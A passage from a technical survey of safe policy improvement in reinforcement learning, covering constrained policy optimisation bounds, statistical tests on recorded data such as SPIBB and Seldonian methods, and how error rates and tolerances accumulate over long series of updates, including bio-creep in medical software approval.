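where ε is the size of the largest average cost advantage that the new policy has in any state. This bound uses the average divergence, which practical algorithms actually control, so it fits practice better than the 2015 bound. But it depends on the square root of D, and for a small D the square root is much larger than D itself.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and D = 0.01, the second term is 1,400. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step has an expected cost of 1 / (1 − γ) = 100, which is the largest possible. The bound therefore allows the cost to exceed its limit by 14 times the largest possible cost. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the second term about 5,600 and the largest possible cost 200.

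ε = 1 is only illustrative, and ε shrinks as the two policies get closer. Still, two of their tasks had a cost limit of 10, and ε would have to be below about 0.034 for the bound to rule out anything there.

They also describe an update that penalises divergence heavily enough to guarantee that the reward never falls and the cost never exceeds its limit, provided that the first policy is within the limit. Its steps would be very small when γ is close to 1, so they built the approximate version and added precautions. If an update breaks the limit and no permitted step would bring the policy back within it, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. The algorithm also adds a margin to the cost, usually a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few time steps.

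In the experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close. Another method, which adjusted its penalty for harm during training, usually ended within the limit but exceeded it at times along the way. In one task it roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when a four-legged robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. A fixed penalty did worse. With a weight of 1, the same robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. CPO tends to oscillate around the limit, however, because its cost estimates are noisy and the limit affects the update only when the policy is already near it.

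CPO enforces a fixed limit on expected cost, but an engineer who wants the policy to get no less safe could set that limit to the starting policy's expected cost. The guaranteed version of the update would then never raise the expected cost above its initial level.

### Choosing the step size and the amount of data

The trust-region proof treats the advantages as known. A program has to estimate what it needs from samples, and Papini and colleagues address this.

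Their method is a form of policy gradient. The program runs the current policy N times, where N is the batch size. It uses the results to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise expected return fastest. It then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount that depends on the step size. An update can make the policy worse if the step is so long that it overshoots, or if the estimate is so noisy that it points the wrong way.

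To control overshooting, Papini and colleagues prove that for a wide class of policies, including the common Gaussian and softmax types, there is a limit L on how sharply performance can curve as the parameters change. To control noise, they bound the variance of the gradient estimate. In its simplest form the reasoning goes as follows. Let g be the length of the estimated gradient, and let e be a bound on its error that holds with high probability. With step size h, the improvement is at least

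h · g · (g − e) − ½ · L · h² · g²

If g is larger than e, a short enough step guarantees an improvement. A step size of (1 − e/g) / L gives the largest guaranteed improvement, which is (g − e)² / (2L). If g is smaller than e, the true gradient might point the opposite way, so no step is guaranteed to improve the policy and the program has to collect more data.

Suppose L = 100, g = 2 and e = 1. The best step size and the guaranteed improvement are then both 0.005. Four times as many runs would roughly halve the error, which raises the step size to 0.0075 and slightly more than doubles the guaranteed improvement, to about 0.011. As the policy approaches a local optimum, the gradient shrinks, and the batches have to keep growing to detect it. This is why Papini and colleagues choose the step size and the batch size together, and adjust both during training.

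Requiring such a proof for every update can slow learning or stop it entirely. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* describes a test of a similar method on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. With a well-chosen learning rate, the method improved both return and cost, more slowly than ordinary policy gradient but with much less variation between runs. With little data, it made no updates because it could not guarantee an improvement with enough confidence. That is the right behaviour if the starting policy is good, but it makes the method useless where data is scarce. Even with plenty of data, the guarantee for each update holds only with high probability, so the chance of at least one bad update rises with each update.

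### A learned filter for dangerous actions

Another approach is to let the policy change freely and block its dangerous actions. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a second network alongside the policy. This safety critic estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a failure, such as a fall. The robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable. On the real task, the program blocks any action whose estimate is above a threshold, also written ε. If every action is above the threshold, the program picks the one with the lowest estimate.

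Their theorem is close to the short argument. A policy is ε-safe if its discounted probability of failure is below ε. If the initial policy is ε-safe and the critic is optimal, meaning its estimates are exactly right, every later policy in training is ε-safe too. This is still an absolute standard, because a policy may become less safe as long as its discounted probability of failure stays below ε.

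The proof assumes an optimal critic, which is a strong assumption because the critic is a neural network trained on limited experience. The practice data must also cover every state and action the robot later meets, and every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state. The most restrictive assumption is that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε. The proof therefore does not cover small risks that recur. Suppose a walking robot has a 1 percent chance of falling at every step. Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.7 for safety by default, with ε at 10 percent. The robot's discounted probability of failure is then about 2 percent, well under the threshold. But over 500 steps, the length of a run in their walking task, it would have a 99 percent chance of falling.

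They made these assumptions only for the proof, not for the experiments, which were all simulations. In a navigation task, the robot fell into a lava pit in about 1 percent of attempts while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, roughly a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, though ordinary training produced better rotations. The critic clearly reduced failures, but the theorem doesn't explain by how much, because its conditions did not hold.

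The starting policy can also remain available as a fallback. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy that need not be very good, obtained for example from old data or a simulator. The method explores using a model of the world with uncertainty estimates, and returns to the cautious policy when pessimistic predictions from the model make that necessary. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout learning. The initial policy's safety matters throughout training because the method may have to fall back on it at any time.

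### Starting outside the safe set

Many learning systems don't have a safe policy to start from. A newly initialised neural network controlling a robot, for example, hasn't yet been trained to meet the safety constraints. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) therefore make the policy safer gradually instead of forcing it to meet the constraints at once. Each update has two stages. The first solves a simplified problem in which the policy doesn't have to be a neural network. The researchers prove that this solution moves closer to the set of policies that meet the constraints. The second stage trains the neural network to imitate the solution.

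If, for example, each update removed a tenth of the remaining excess risk, a policy that began 20 percentage points above its limit would be about 7 points above it after ten updates. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this type converge to the safe set. They report that even the simplest algorithm based on their theory matched or beat highly tuned competing algorithms in difficult constrained tasks, and trained more stably, especially early on. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) applies a related idea to tasks where the target is zero cost. Each update aims for a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available and uses any remaining room to improve reward.

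A convergence guarantee covers only where training ends up, so it is weaker than a guarantee for every policy along the way. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) aims for the stronger guarantee that training returns a safe policy whenever someone stops it. Without that guarantee, a policy that learns on a real machine could start out failing 30 percent of the time, get slightly safer with every update, and still be dangerous for most of its training.

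## Statistical guarantees from recorded data and tests

The proofs about training updates limit how far a policy may move at each step. An engineer can instead leave the training method unchanged and judge the finished policy from test runs of it or from records of the old policy. Such a guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and its strength depends mostly on the amount of data.

### Test runs without a failure

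If a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean runs, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that

failure rate ≤ 3/n

This takes about 3,000 runs without a failure for a limit of one failure in a thousand runs, and about 3 million for a limit of one in a million. If each run lasts ten minutes and they are done one after another, the first test takes three weeks and the second 57 years. Road tests of self-driving cars need so many miles for the same reason.

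If one run fails, the number of runs required rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails on average once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance is 74 percent.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 test scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the policy does the same thing in every repetition. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The bound also assumes that the policy will later run in the same conditions, with the same mix of easy and hard cases. Finally, it assumes that every failure is detected. If the monitoring equipment misses half of them, the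 upper limit doubles to 6/n.

Repeated testing can also give a misleading result. If a team tests 14 policies for 3,000 runs each, and each policy fails on average once in a thousand runs, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will show no failures.

Clean records are better suited to testing an absolute limit than the no-degradation criterion. Suppose the old and new controllers have each completed 3,000 runs without a failure. Either failure rate could be anywhere from zero to one in a thousand, so the records don't show that the new controller is no worse. If no increase in the failure rate is tolerated, more clean runs of the new controller would not show it either, because the old controller might never fail. If an increase of one in a thousand is tolerated, the new controller passes, but it would pass whatever the old controller's failure rate was, so the tolerance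 acts as an absolute limit.

### Testing a policy on another policy's records

A more basic drawback of test runs is that someone has to run the new policy to find out whether it is safe. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by testing the new policy on data that another policy collected. As is usual in this literature, their safety condition concerns return. The algorithm may have at most a chosen probability, 5 percent in their experiments, of outputting a policy whose expected return is below a chosen level, typically the baseline's. In one of their tasks, choosing which adverts to show to visitors to a website, an "unsafe" policy is just one that is worse at choosing adverts.

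The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the recorded runs, with a fifth for training and the rest for testing.
2. Use the training runs to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test runs to estimate the candidate's return and compute a lower confidence limit for it.
4. Adopt the candidate if this limit is at least as high as the baseline's return. Otherwise keep the baseline.

The program splits the data because a policy chosen for doing well on certain runs tends to look good on those runs. If the program tested two policies on all the data and accepted either one that passed, its chance of a wrong approval could double to 10 percent, and a real search covers far more than two policies. With a split, the program tests only one policy, on runs it did not use to choose that policy.

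The third step depends on importance weighting. The recorded runs show what happened under the old policy, so the program gives more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run is a product over all its steps:

weight = product of [ new policy's probability of the action ÷ old policy's probability of the action ]

The average of weight × return is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, provided the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

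Suppose the old policy tosses a coin between actions A and B at each of ten steps, and the new one chooses A 90 percent of the time. A run consisting entirely of A has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The new policy would produce such a run 35 percent of the time, but the old policy produces one only once in 1,024 runs, so a hundred recorded runs would probably not contain one.

This makes the estimates very uneven, with many small values and a few huge ones. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the lower limit. The most cautious method caps the largest values and makes no assumption about how the estimates are distributed. It is the only one with a strict guarantee for a given amount of data. The second is a standard t-test, which treats the average of the estimates as normally distributed. The third is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the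 average varies. In 100,000 simulated trials with similarly skewed data, the cautious limit was never wrong, while the bootstrap was wrong about 5 percent of the time, which was the intended rate.

In the mountain-car task, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a steep hill, the program using the cautious limit never approved a new policy with 50 recorded runs and needed about 900 to approve an improvement. It needed only 400 when it also restricted how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. A restriction of 50 percent, for example, means that an action with a probability of 40 percent under the initial policy must have a probability between 20 and 70 percent under the candidate. With the bootstrap, the program approved improvements with as few as 50 runs. In a simple grid task, conservative policy iteration, which mixes in a little of the new policy, needed more runs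 to make its first change than the researchers could fit on their plots.

The program approved policies worse than the required level in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases in the mountain-car task and never in the other two, although its setting allowed 5 percent. The evidence is weaker for the advertising task, where Thomas and colleagues averaged the results over only ten trials. Ten trials without an error are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of up to 26 percent. These tests also used a version of the algorithm that adopts one policy after another and reuses earlier test data. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the reuse makes the tests slightly biased, but they chose it because it lets the test set keep growing.

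The test treated the required level as exact, but it was an estimate of the initial policy's return. If that estimate is too low, the program can approve a policy worse than the initial policy without breaking its guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because this assumption fails.

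The method also needs a baseline that varies its actions. Fixed rules, such as those in the chiller plant, always choose the same action in the same situation, so their records contain no information about the alternatives. Scholl and colleagues had this problem with a hand-written policy for steering a boat near a waterfall, so they made it choose at random some of the time.

### Testing for harm instead of return

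In 2019 Thomas and a larger group of researchers published a general form of this design, the Seldonian framework, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes one or more conditions on the behaviour of the result, each as a quantity g that should not be above zero, and chooses a permitted probability of error α for each condition. The algorithm must then ensure that

P[ g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − α

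If it cannot find a solution that it trusts to meet the conditions, it must report that it found none.

High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which g is the baseline's return minus the new policy's return. But g can also measure harm. For an insulin pump, g could be the new policy's rate of dangerously low blood sugar minus the old policy's rate, which gives a no-degradation criterion, or minus 1 percent, which gives an absolute limit. Researchers have since adapted the framework's test to language models.

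Importance weighting needs more care when estimating harm. If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, the weighted average leaves out the runs containing those actions. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so this can only lower the estimated return, which makes the estimate cautious. In an estimate of harm, the same omission makes the new policy look safer than it is. A designer can avoid this by scoring each run 1 if it had no accident and 0 if it had one, and then computing a lower limit for the average score.

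Rare accidents remain a problem. If the old policy's records contain no accidents, the weighted estimate of the accident rate is zero for every new policy, however reckless. Only the width of the confidence interval can then show that something might be wrong.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Importance weighting works badly for long runs because the weights multiply at every step. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of a run. The alternative is to build a model of the world from the records. For each state and action, the program counts how often each next state followed and averages the rewards. It can then calculate how well any policy would do in the model. But the model may be badly wrong about actions that the records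 rarely contain.

In their work on robust baseline regret, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow looked for the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline, across all models close enough to the data, was as large as possible. Suppose two models of a plant fit the records. In one, the baseline scores 40 and the new policy 45, and in the other, the baseline scores 80 and the new policy 85. A test that compares the new policy's worst score, 45, with the baseline's best, 80, rejects the new policy. A test that compares the two policies within each model accepts it, because the gain is 5 in both.

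Laroche and colleagues object to the approximate method that Petrik's group proposed for this NP-hard problem. The method assumes the model's predictions for the baseline have no error, and relies on a conservative final test that failed every time in their experiments.

Their own method, SPIBB, is much simpler. It counts how often each action was taken in each state in the records. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must choose that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough data.

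Suppose that in some state the baseline chooses actions A, B, C and D with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, and only A and B have enough data. If B has the higher estimated value, the new policy chooses B 80 percent of the time, C 15 percent and D 5 percent. It chooses D 5 percent of the time no matter how good or bad the few records of D look. In a second version of the algorithm, the new policy may choose a rarely seen action less often than the baseline but not more often, so it could stop choosing D.

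Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent tries to reach the opposite corner but moves in the intended direction only 75 percent of the time. They generated data and trained policies 100,000 times, then measured the average result and the average of the worst 1 percent. Ordinary learning from the model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even with a lot of data. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, and ordinary learning rated such an action highly if it happened to turn out well. SPIBB had to copy the baseline in those cases. Its worst results stayed at or above the baseline's level, except that the first version did slightly worse when both the threshold and the dataset were small.

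Plain caution did not work nearly as well. A method that maximised the worst-case return learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. Another method, which subtracted a penalty for rarely seen actions, did very well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003 but still failed badly in some runs with little data. At 0.004 or more, it too could stay away from the goal, and at 0.002 or less it behaved like ordinary learning.

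The benefit of SPIBB depends on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated problems with 50 states and a very good baseline, every other method fell below the baseline in its worst 1 percent of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was better and also safe, and SPIBB was too conservative when there was little data.

A neural-network version of SPIBB learned to steer a simulated helicopter from 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Ordinary deep learning produced policies that scored worse than the baseline on average, and their worst tenth of runs averaged the lowest possible score. SPIBB beat the baseline's average with a threshold of 1 or more, and the baseline's average over its worst tenth of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. A helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so the program counted similar states instead of identical ones, which the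 main theorem doesn't cover. The score combined a penalty for flying too fast with a reward for where the helicopter left the area, so a policy could score better while speeding more.

### How much data the bound needs

The theorem for the first version of SPIBB applies to problems with a finite number of states. With probability at least 1 − α,

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) + predicted gain − [4v_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2ˢ / α) )

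Here S is the number of states (the exponent in 2ˢ is the same number), A is the number of actions and v_max is the largest size that a return can have. The predicted gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. To work out in advance how much data is enough, set the predicted gain to zero and require the last term to be at most the tolerance τ:

N = 32 × v_max² / [τ² (1 − γ)²] × ln(2 × S × A × 2ˢ / α)

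In a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and a tolerance of a tenth of v_max, the fraction is 32 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. The program is not allowed to change the probability of an action in a state until the records contain that action in that state 8.2 million times. To be free to change the probabilities of all 100 state-action pairs, it needs at least 820 million recorded steps.

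| Example | Visits needed per pair |
|---|---|
| As above | 8.2 million |
| Confidence of 99 percent instead of 95 | 8.7 million |
| 100 states instead of 25 | 25 million |
| Tolerance of 0.2 × v_max instead of 0.1 | 2 million |
| γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 820 million |

Raising the confidence level takes very little extra data, but looking further ahead takes a great deal more. If the model predicts an improvement of 0.1 × v_max, the same guarantee takes only a quarter of the data, about 2 million visits.

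In this example, the earlier theory for learning without copying the baseline required about 2 million visits to each of the 100 pairs. SPIBB requires four times as many, but only to the pairs it changes, so a single rare action no longer prevents all improvement.

None of the experiments came near these numbers. The main comparisons used thresholds of 20 visits or fewer. In the grid task, where γ was 0.95, a threshold of 20 guarantees only that the new policy loses no more than about 128 times v_max, although no policy could lose more than twice v_max. The second version of SPIBB, which has no proof, was safer than the first in most of the experiments. So the good results are evidence that copying the baseline works, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

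Scholl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the boat and the waterfall, a problem with 25 states and 5 actions. They wanted a guarantee that the new policy would score no more than 8 points below the baseline, and calculated that SPIBB would need 1,832,114 visits to each state-action pair. That figure corresponds to α = 0.95 instead of 0.05, and for 95 percent confidence the formula gives about 2.07 million. Either number is impractically large for such a small problem, and they left SPIBB out of the test.

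Part of the requirement comes from the term 2ˢ, which allows for an action leading to any of the S states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove this term by rewriting each action as a series of two-way choices. For example, an action that leads to one of four states with equal probability becomes a 1/4 chance of the first state, then a 1/3 chance of the second if the first did not occur, then an even chance between the last two. The rewritten problem has more states, but each step has only two possible outcomes. Every policy keeps the same value, and the rewriting is only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change.

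The required number of visits then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. With the size of the rewritten problem in the formula, the 8.2 million visits fall to between 4 and 5 million. For a problem with 1,000 states, the requirement falls by a factor of more than 30. The formula still includes the factor 1 / [τ² (1 − γ)²], which multiplies the requirement by 10,000 in the small example. Wienhöft and colleagues also say that people tune N because the theoretical number is often too large to use. The original guarantee no longer applies when N is chosen this way.

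### A softer rule with a flawed proof

A threshold treats an action seen 19 times very differently from one seen 20 times. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a limit, ε, on the total change to the policy in each state. The new policy may change the probability of any action, but a change counts more toward the limit if the action is rare in the records.

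The safety proof assumed that, when the baseline is in control, the expected uncertainty at the next step is always less than 1/γ times the uncertainty at the current step. The uncertainty about a state-action pair is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the pair appears in the records.

Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample. A start state has one action, which leads to one of two end states with equal probability. After 100 runs, the records contain the start state 100 times but each end state only about 50 times. The uncertainty at the end states is therefore about √2 times as high, an increase of 41 percent, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the assumption allows an increase of only 11 percent. The increase grows with the number of end states, so for any discount factor above zero, a problem of this kind with enough end states breaks the assumption. In randomly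 generated problems with discount factors above 0.6, they also found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held everywhere.

The counterexample shows that the proof fails, but not that the algorithm produces bad policies. In benchmarks with 10,000 repetitions, the soft version did better than the original SPIBB, whose proof is sound, both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs.

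To repair the proof, Scholl and colleagues added a requirement. In every state, the new policy's choices must have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's. This is the condition from the performance-difference lemma, applied to estimates from the records. The loss is then at most

ε × g_max / (1 − γ)

with probability 1 − α, where g_max is the largest size of the total reward in a single run. The estimates must come from independent returns, which is a real restriction when one long run supplies many overlapping ones.

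The corrected algorithm did slightly worse than the unproven one in the benchmarks, where the researchers chose the settings purely for performance. They set α = 1, so the guarantee held with a probability of at least zero. They then repeated the boat task with settings that made the guarantee meaningful. In the table, the corrected algorithm uses a tighter estimate of uncertainty that accounts for how much the returns vary. DUIPI is an older method that lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions, and its guarantee relies on several approximations. The baseline scored 29.5, and the best possible policy scores 43.1.

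| Recorded steps | Corrected soft method, worst 1% of runs | Its guaranteed minimum | DUIPI, worst 1% of runs | Its guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

A guaranteed minimum of 21.5 is weak, because a policy that chooses every action at random scores 20.7. With 500,000 steps, DUIPI's minimum was above the baseline's score, which supported a claim of improvement. But DUIPI assumes that the errors in its estimates are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them, so its minimum is less certain than it appears in the table. All the guarantees held in every run, although the settings required them to hold in only 99 percent of runs, which suggests that they were looser than necessary.

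### Keeping the baseline where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* uses a different rule for when to keep the baseline. It deals with single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, so there are no long products of weights. The method uses half of the training data to find the best-performing policy and others that do nearly as well. It changes each of these policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among the abstaining policies, with a small bonus for each abstention. Wherever the chosen policy abstains, the method uses the baseline's decision.

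SPIBB keeps the baseline's choice wherever there are few records. The abstention method can keep the baseline's choice even where there are many records, if treating the patient makes so little difference that good policies disagree about whether to treat.

In the experiments, the program tried five sizes of bonus and tested the resulting policies one by one on separate data. Five tests give five chances of a wrong approval, so the program allowed each test a 1 percent chance of error to keep the total at 5 percent. Each test measured the difference between the new policy and the baseline on the same data, which accounts for uncertainty about the baseline's performance. Thomas and colleagues left out this uncertainty when they compared the new policy with a fixed number.

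The measured error rate of at most 5 percent comes from more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, with only 100 for each setting. The rate for any one setting is therefore rough, since five mistakes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 10 percent. A mistake here again means a lower average outcome, so the error rate doesn't count policies that help most patients and harm a few as mistakes.

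With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than high-confidence policy improvement did, and found larger ones. With 500 or fewer, skipping the abstentions and testing the best-performing policy against the baseline worked better.

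## What happens over a long series of updates

The short argument for the no-degradation criterion is an induction, so it requires every update to preserve safety. Statistical tests for a single update allow a small chance of error, typically 5 percent, and often a small tolerance as well. These allowances can add up over many updates. The chiller controller retrained every day, or about 90 times in a three-month trial.

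### How small errors add up

Suppose that each of 20 independent updates has a 5 percent chance of making the policy less safe. The chance that all 20 are harmless is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so there is a 64 percent chance of at least one harmful update. If the updates are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent, but the expected number of harmful updates is still one.

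A test with a 5 percent error rate may do better than this, because it can only approve a harmful candidate if someone submits one. If one candidate in ten is harmful and the test approves 5 percent of those, 0.5 percent of all candidates are harmful and get approved. Over 20 candidates, the chance of approving at least one harmful update is about 10 percent.

Tolerances add up even if every test result is correct. If the failure rate starts at 1 percent and each update may add 0.1 percentage points, the rate can reach 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3 percent after 20 updates. A relative tolerance compounds. If each update may raise the failure rate by 0.5 percent of its current value, the rate can be 65 percent higher after 100 updates, because 1.005¹⁰⁰ is about 1.65. After 500 updates, it can be about 12 times its starting value.

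These are worst cases, in which every update uses its whole tolerance. If updates raised and lowered the failure rate at random, the changes would partly cancel. But a developer who can make a system faster or cheaper by giving up a little safety has a reason to use the tolerance every time. The same can happen between companies if each accepts as much risk as its rivals' latest release.

### Comparing with the original policy

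The simplest remedy for accumulating tolerances is to keep the baseline fixed. If the original policy fails 1 percent of the time and every later policy may be at most 0.1 percentage points worse than the original, the failure rate can't exceed 1.1 percent after 20 updates or 2,000.

A fixed baseline becomes outdated and lets later updates undo earlier gains. It also doesn't reduce errors in the tests. Each comparison with the original still has a 5 percent chance of approving a policy that is too dangerous, so a developer who keeps submitting such policies will get one approved after about 20 attempts on average.

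### An error budget

A tester can limit the total chance of error by setting an error budget for the whole series and giving each test a smaller share of it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programs that modify themselves. The original Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test that the change improves a chosen score.

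One of their schedules allows the k-th test an error probability of

α_k = α / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum over all tests is α(1 − ½ + ½ − ⅓ + …), which never exceeds α. The chance of at least one wrong approval is at most the sum of each test's chance of one, even if the tests are not independent. With α at 5 percent, the chance that every approved change is a real improvement is at least 95 percent, however long the series. This repairs the inductive step for whatever the score measures.

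The guarantee holds only if the tester chooses the candidate before collecting the data used to judge it, and counts failed tests as well as successful ones. Restarting the program must not reset the count. The program must also be unable to change the test, the test data or the record of the remaining budget. If the developers change the score, they need a new argument for the guarantee.

The price is more test data. Suppose that each candidate's true score is 2 percentage points higher than the current system's, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of approving it. A formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test yields these sufficient numbers of test cases:

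| Test | Permitted chance of error | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any test, with no shared budget | 5% | 45,000 |
| 1st with a 5% budget | 2.5% | 51,000 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 91,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 113,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 144,000 |

The permitted error falls by a factor of 500,000 between the first test and the thousandth, but the number of cases needed less than triples, because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. If the tester used only 51,000 cases for every test, the 100th candidate would need a measured gain of 2.2 points to pass, and a candidate with a true gain of 2 points would fail more often than not. Confirming a true gain of 0.1 points instead of 2 takes 400 times as many cases with this test, although tests designed for rare failures can need fewer.

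A tolerance would let through more candidates that are exactly as good as the current system, but the tolerances would add up again if the baseline moved with each update.

In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program tuned the settings of a numerical integration method over 40 rounds. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight test cases, it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. That figure includes changes with no effect, so it overstates the harm. Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, where it approved the first update and rejected the second. They acknowledge that two updates are too few to check the error rate over a long series.

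In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues describe two works by other researchers that build on this idea. The first, SEA, combines a fixed error budget with a wider design for AI agents. The SEA paper does not prove that this combination stays safe when the agent's own changes alter the data it meets. The second, Safe Harness, distinguishes two reasons why progress might stop: the system may fail to propose good changes, or it may have too little data to confirm them.

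### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators faced the problem of accumulating tolerances before machine learning researchers did. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared only with the last one that passed, each can be slightly worse than the one before. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed that manufacturers could update such software under a procedure agreed in advance, without a fresh review each time, but had not specified what the procedure should be. Feng and colleagues compared six:

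- Approve every update.
- Keep the first version forever.
- Compare each update with the latest approved version.
- Compare each update with the original.
- Compare each update with every version approved so far, and budget for the expected number of bad approvals (BAC).
- Make similar comparisons, but earn back some of the budget whenever an update proves better than the previous benchmark (BABR).

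The software was judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose.

In the first simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on either specificity or sensitivity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which one got worse. Each proposal was acceptable by itself, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 time points, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. The table shows the final specificity and sensitivity, averaged over 50 repetitions.

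| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No useful information | 71.2% / 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| BAC | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| BABR | 78.2% / 77.7% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

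When updates were compared with the latest version, the software lost about 7 points on each measure in the steady decline, more than the 5-point margin for any single update. Comparing with the original version prevented most of this loss. In the second simulation, however, it approved about 42 updates and let much of the earlier improvement disappear, because almost any proposal could pass once the software was well above its original level. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they required a new version to be acceptable compared with both the first version and the best earlier one.

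BAC also slowed improvement, so patients would have waited longer for better software. In another simulation, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. Over 20 time points, sensitivity averaged 79.0 percent if the manufacturer could release everything, 77.1 percent with comparisons to the latest version and 75.3 percent with BAC. When the manufacturer instead retrained one model on more and more data, sensitivity averaged 92.2 percent if everything was approved and 82.5 percent with BAC, although both ended at about 95 percent.

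BAC doesn't limit the total number of bad approvals either. Feng and colleagues set it to allow an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points, and the budget becomes available again as old tests leave the window. Over 200 time points, that permits an expected two or three. With an infinitely long window, the budget would never be restored and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing, a problem known as alpha-death. Wu and colleagues can keep approving changes under a permanent budget only by collecting more data for each test. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could instead do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

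All of this assumes that patients and diseases stay much the same, and an error budget does not remove the need for that assumption. In a final simulation, every proposed model was worse than the current one on average, but the models' performance rose and fell at different times, so a bad model could look better for a while. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63 percent, whereas keeping the first version would have given 77 percent. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that the earlier methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and studies approval policies for changing conditions.

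### When to update

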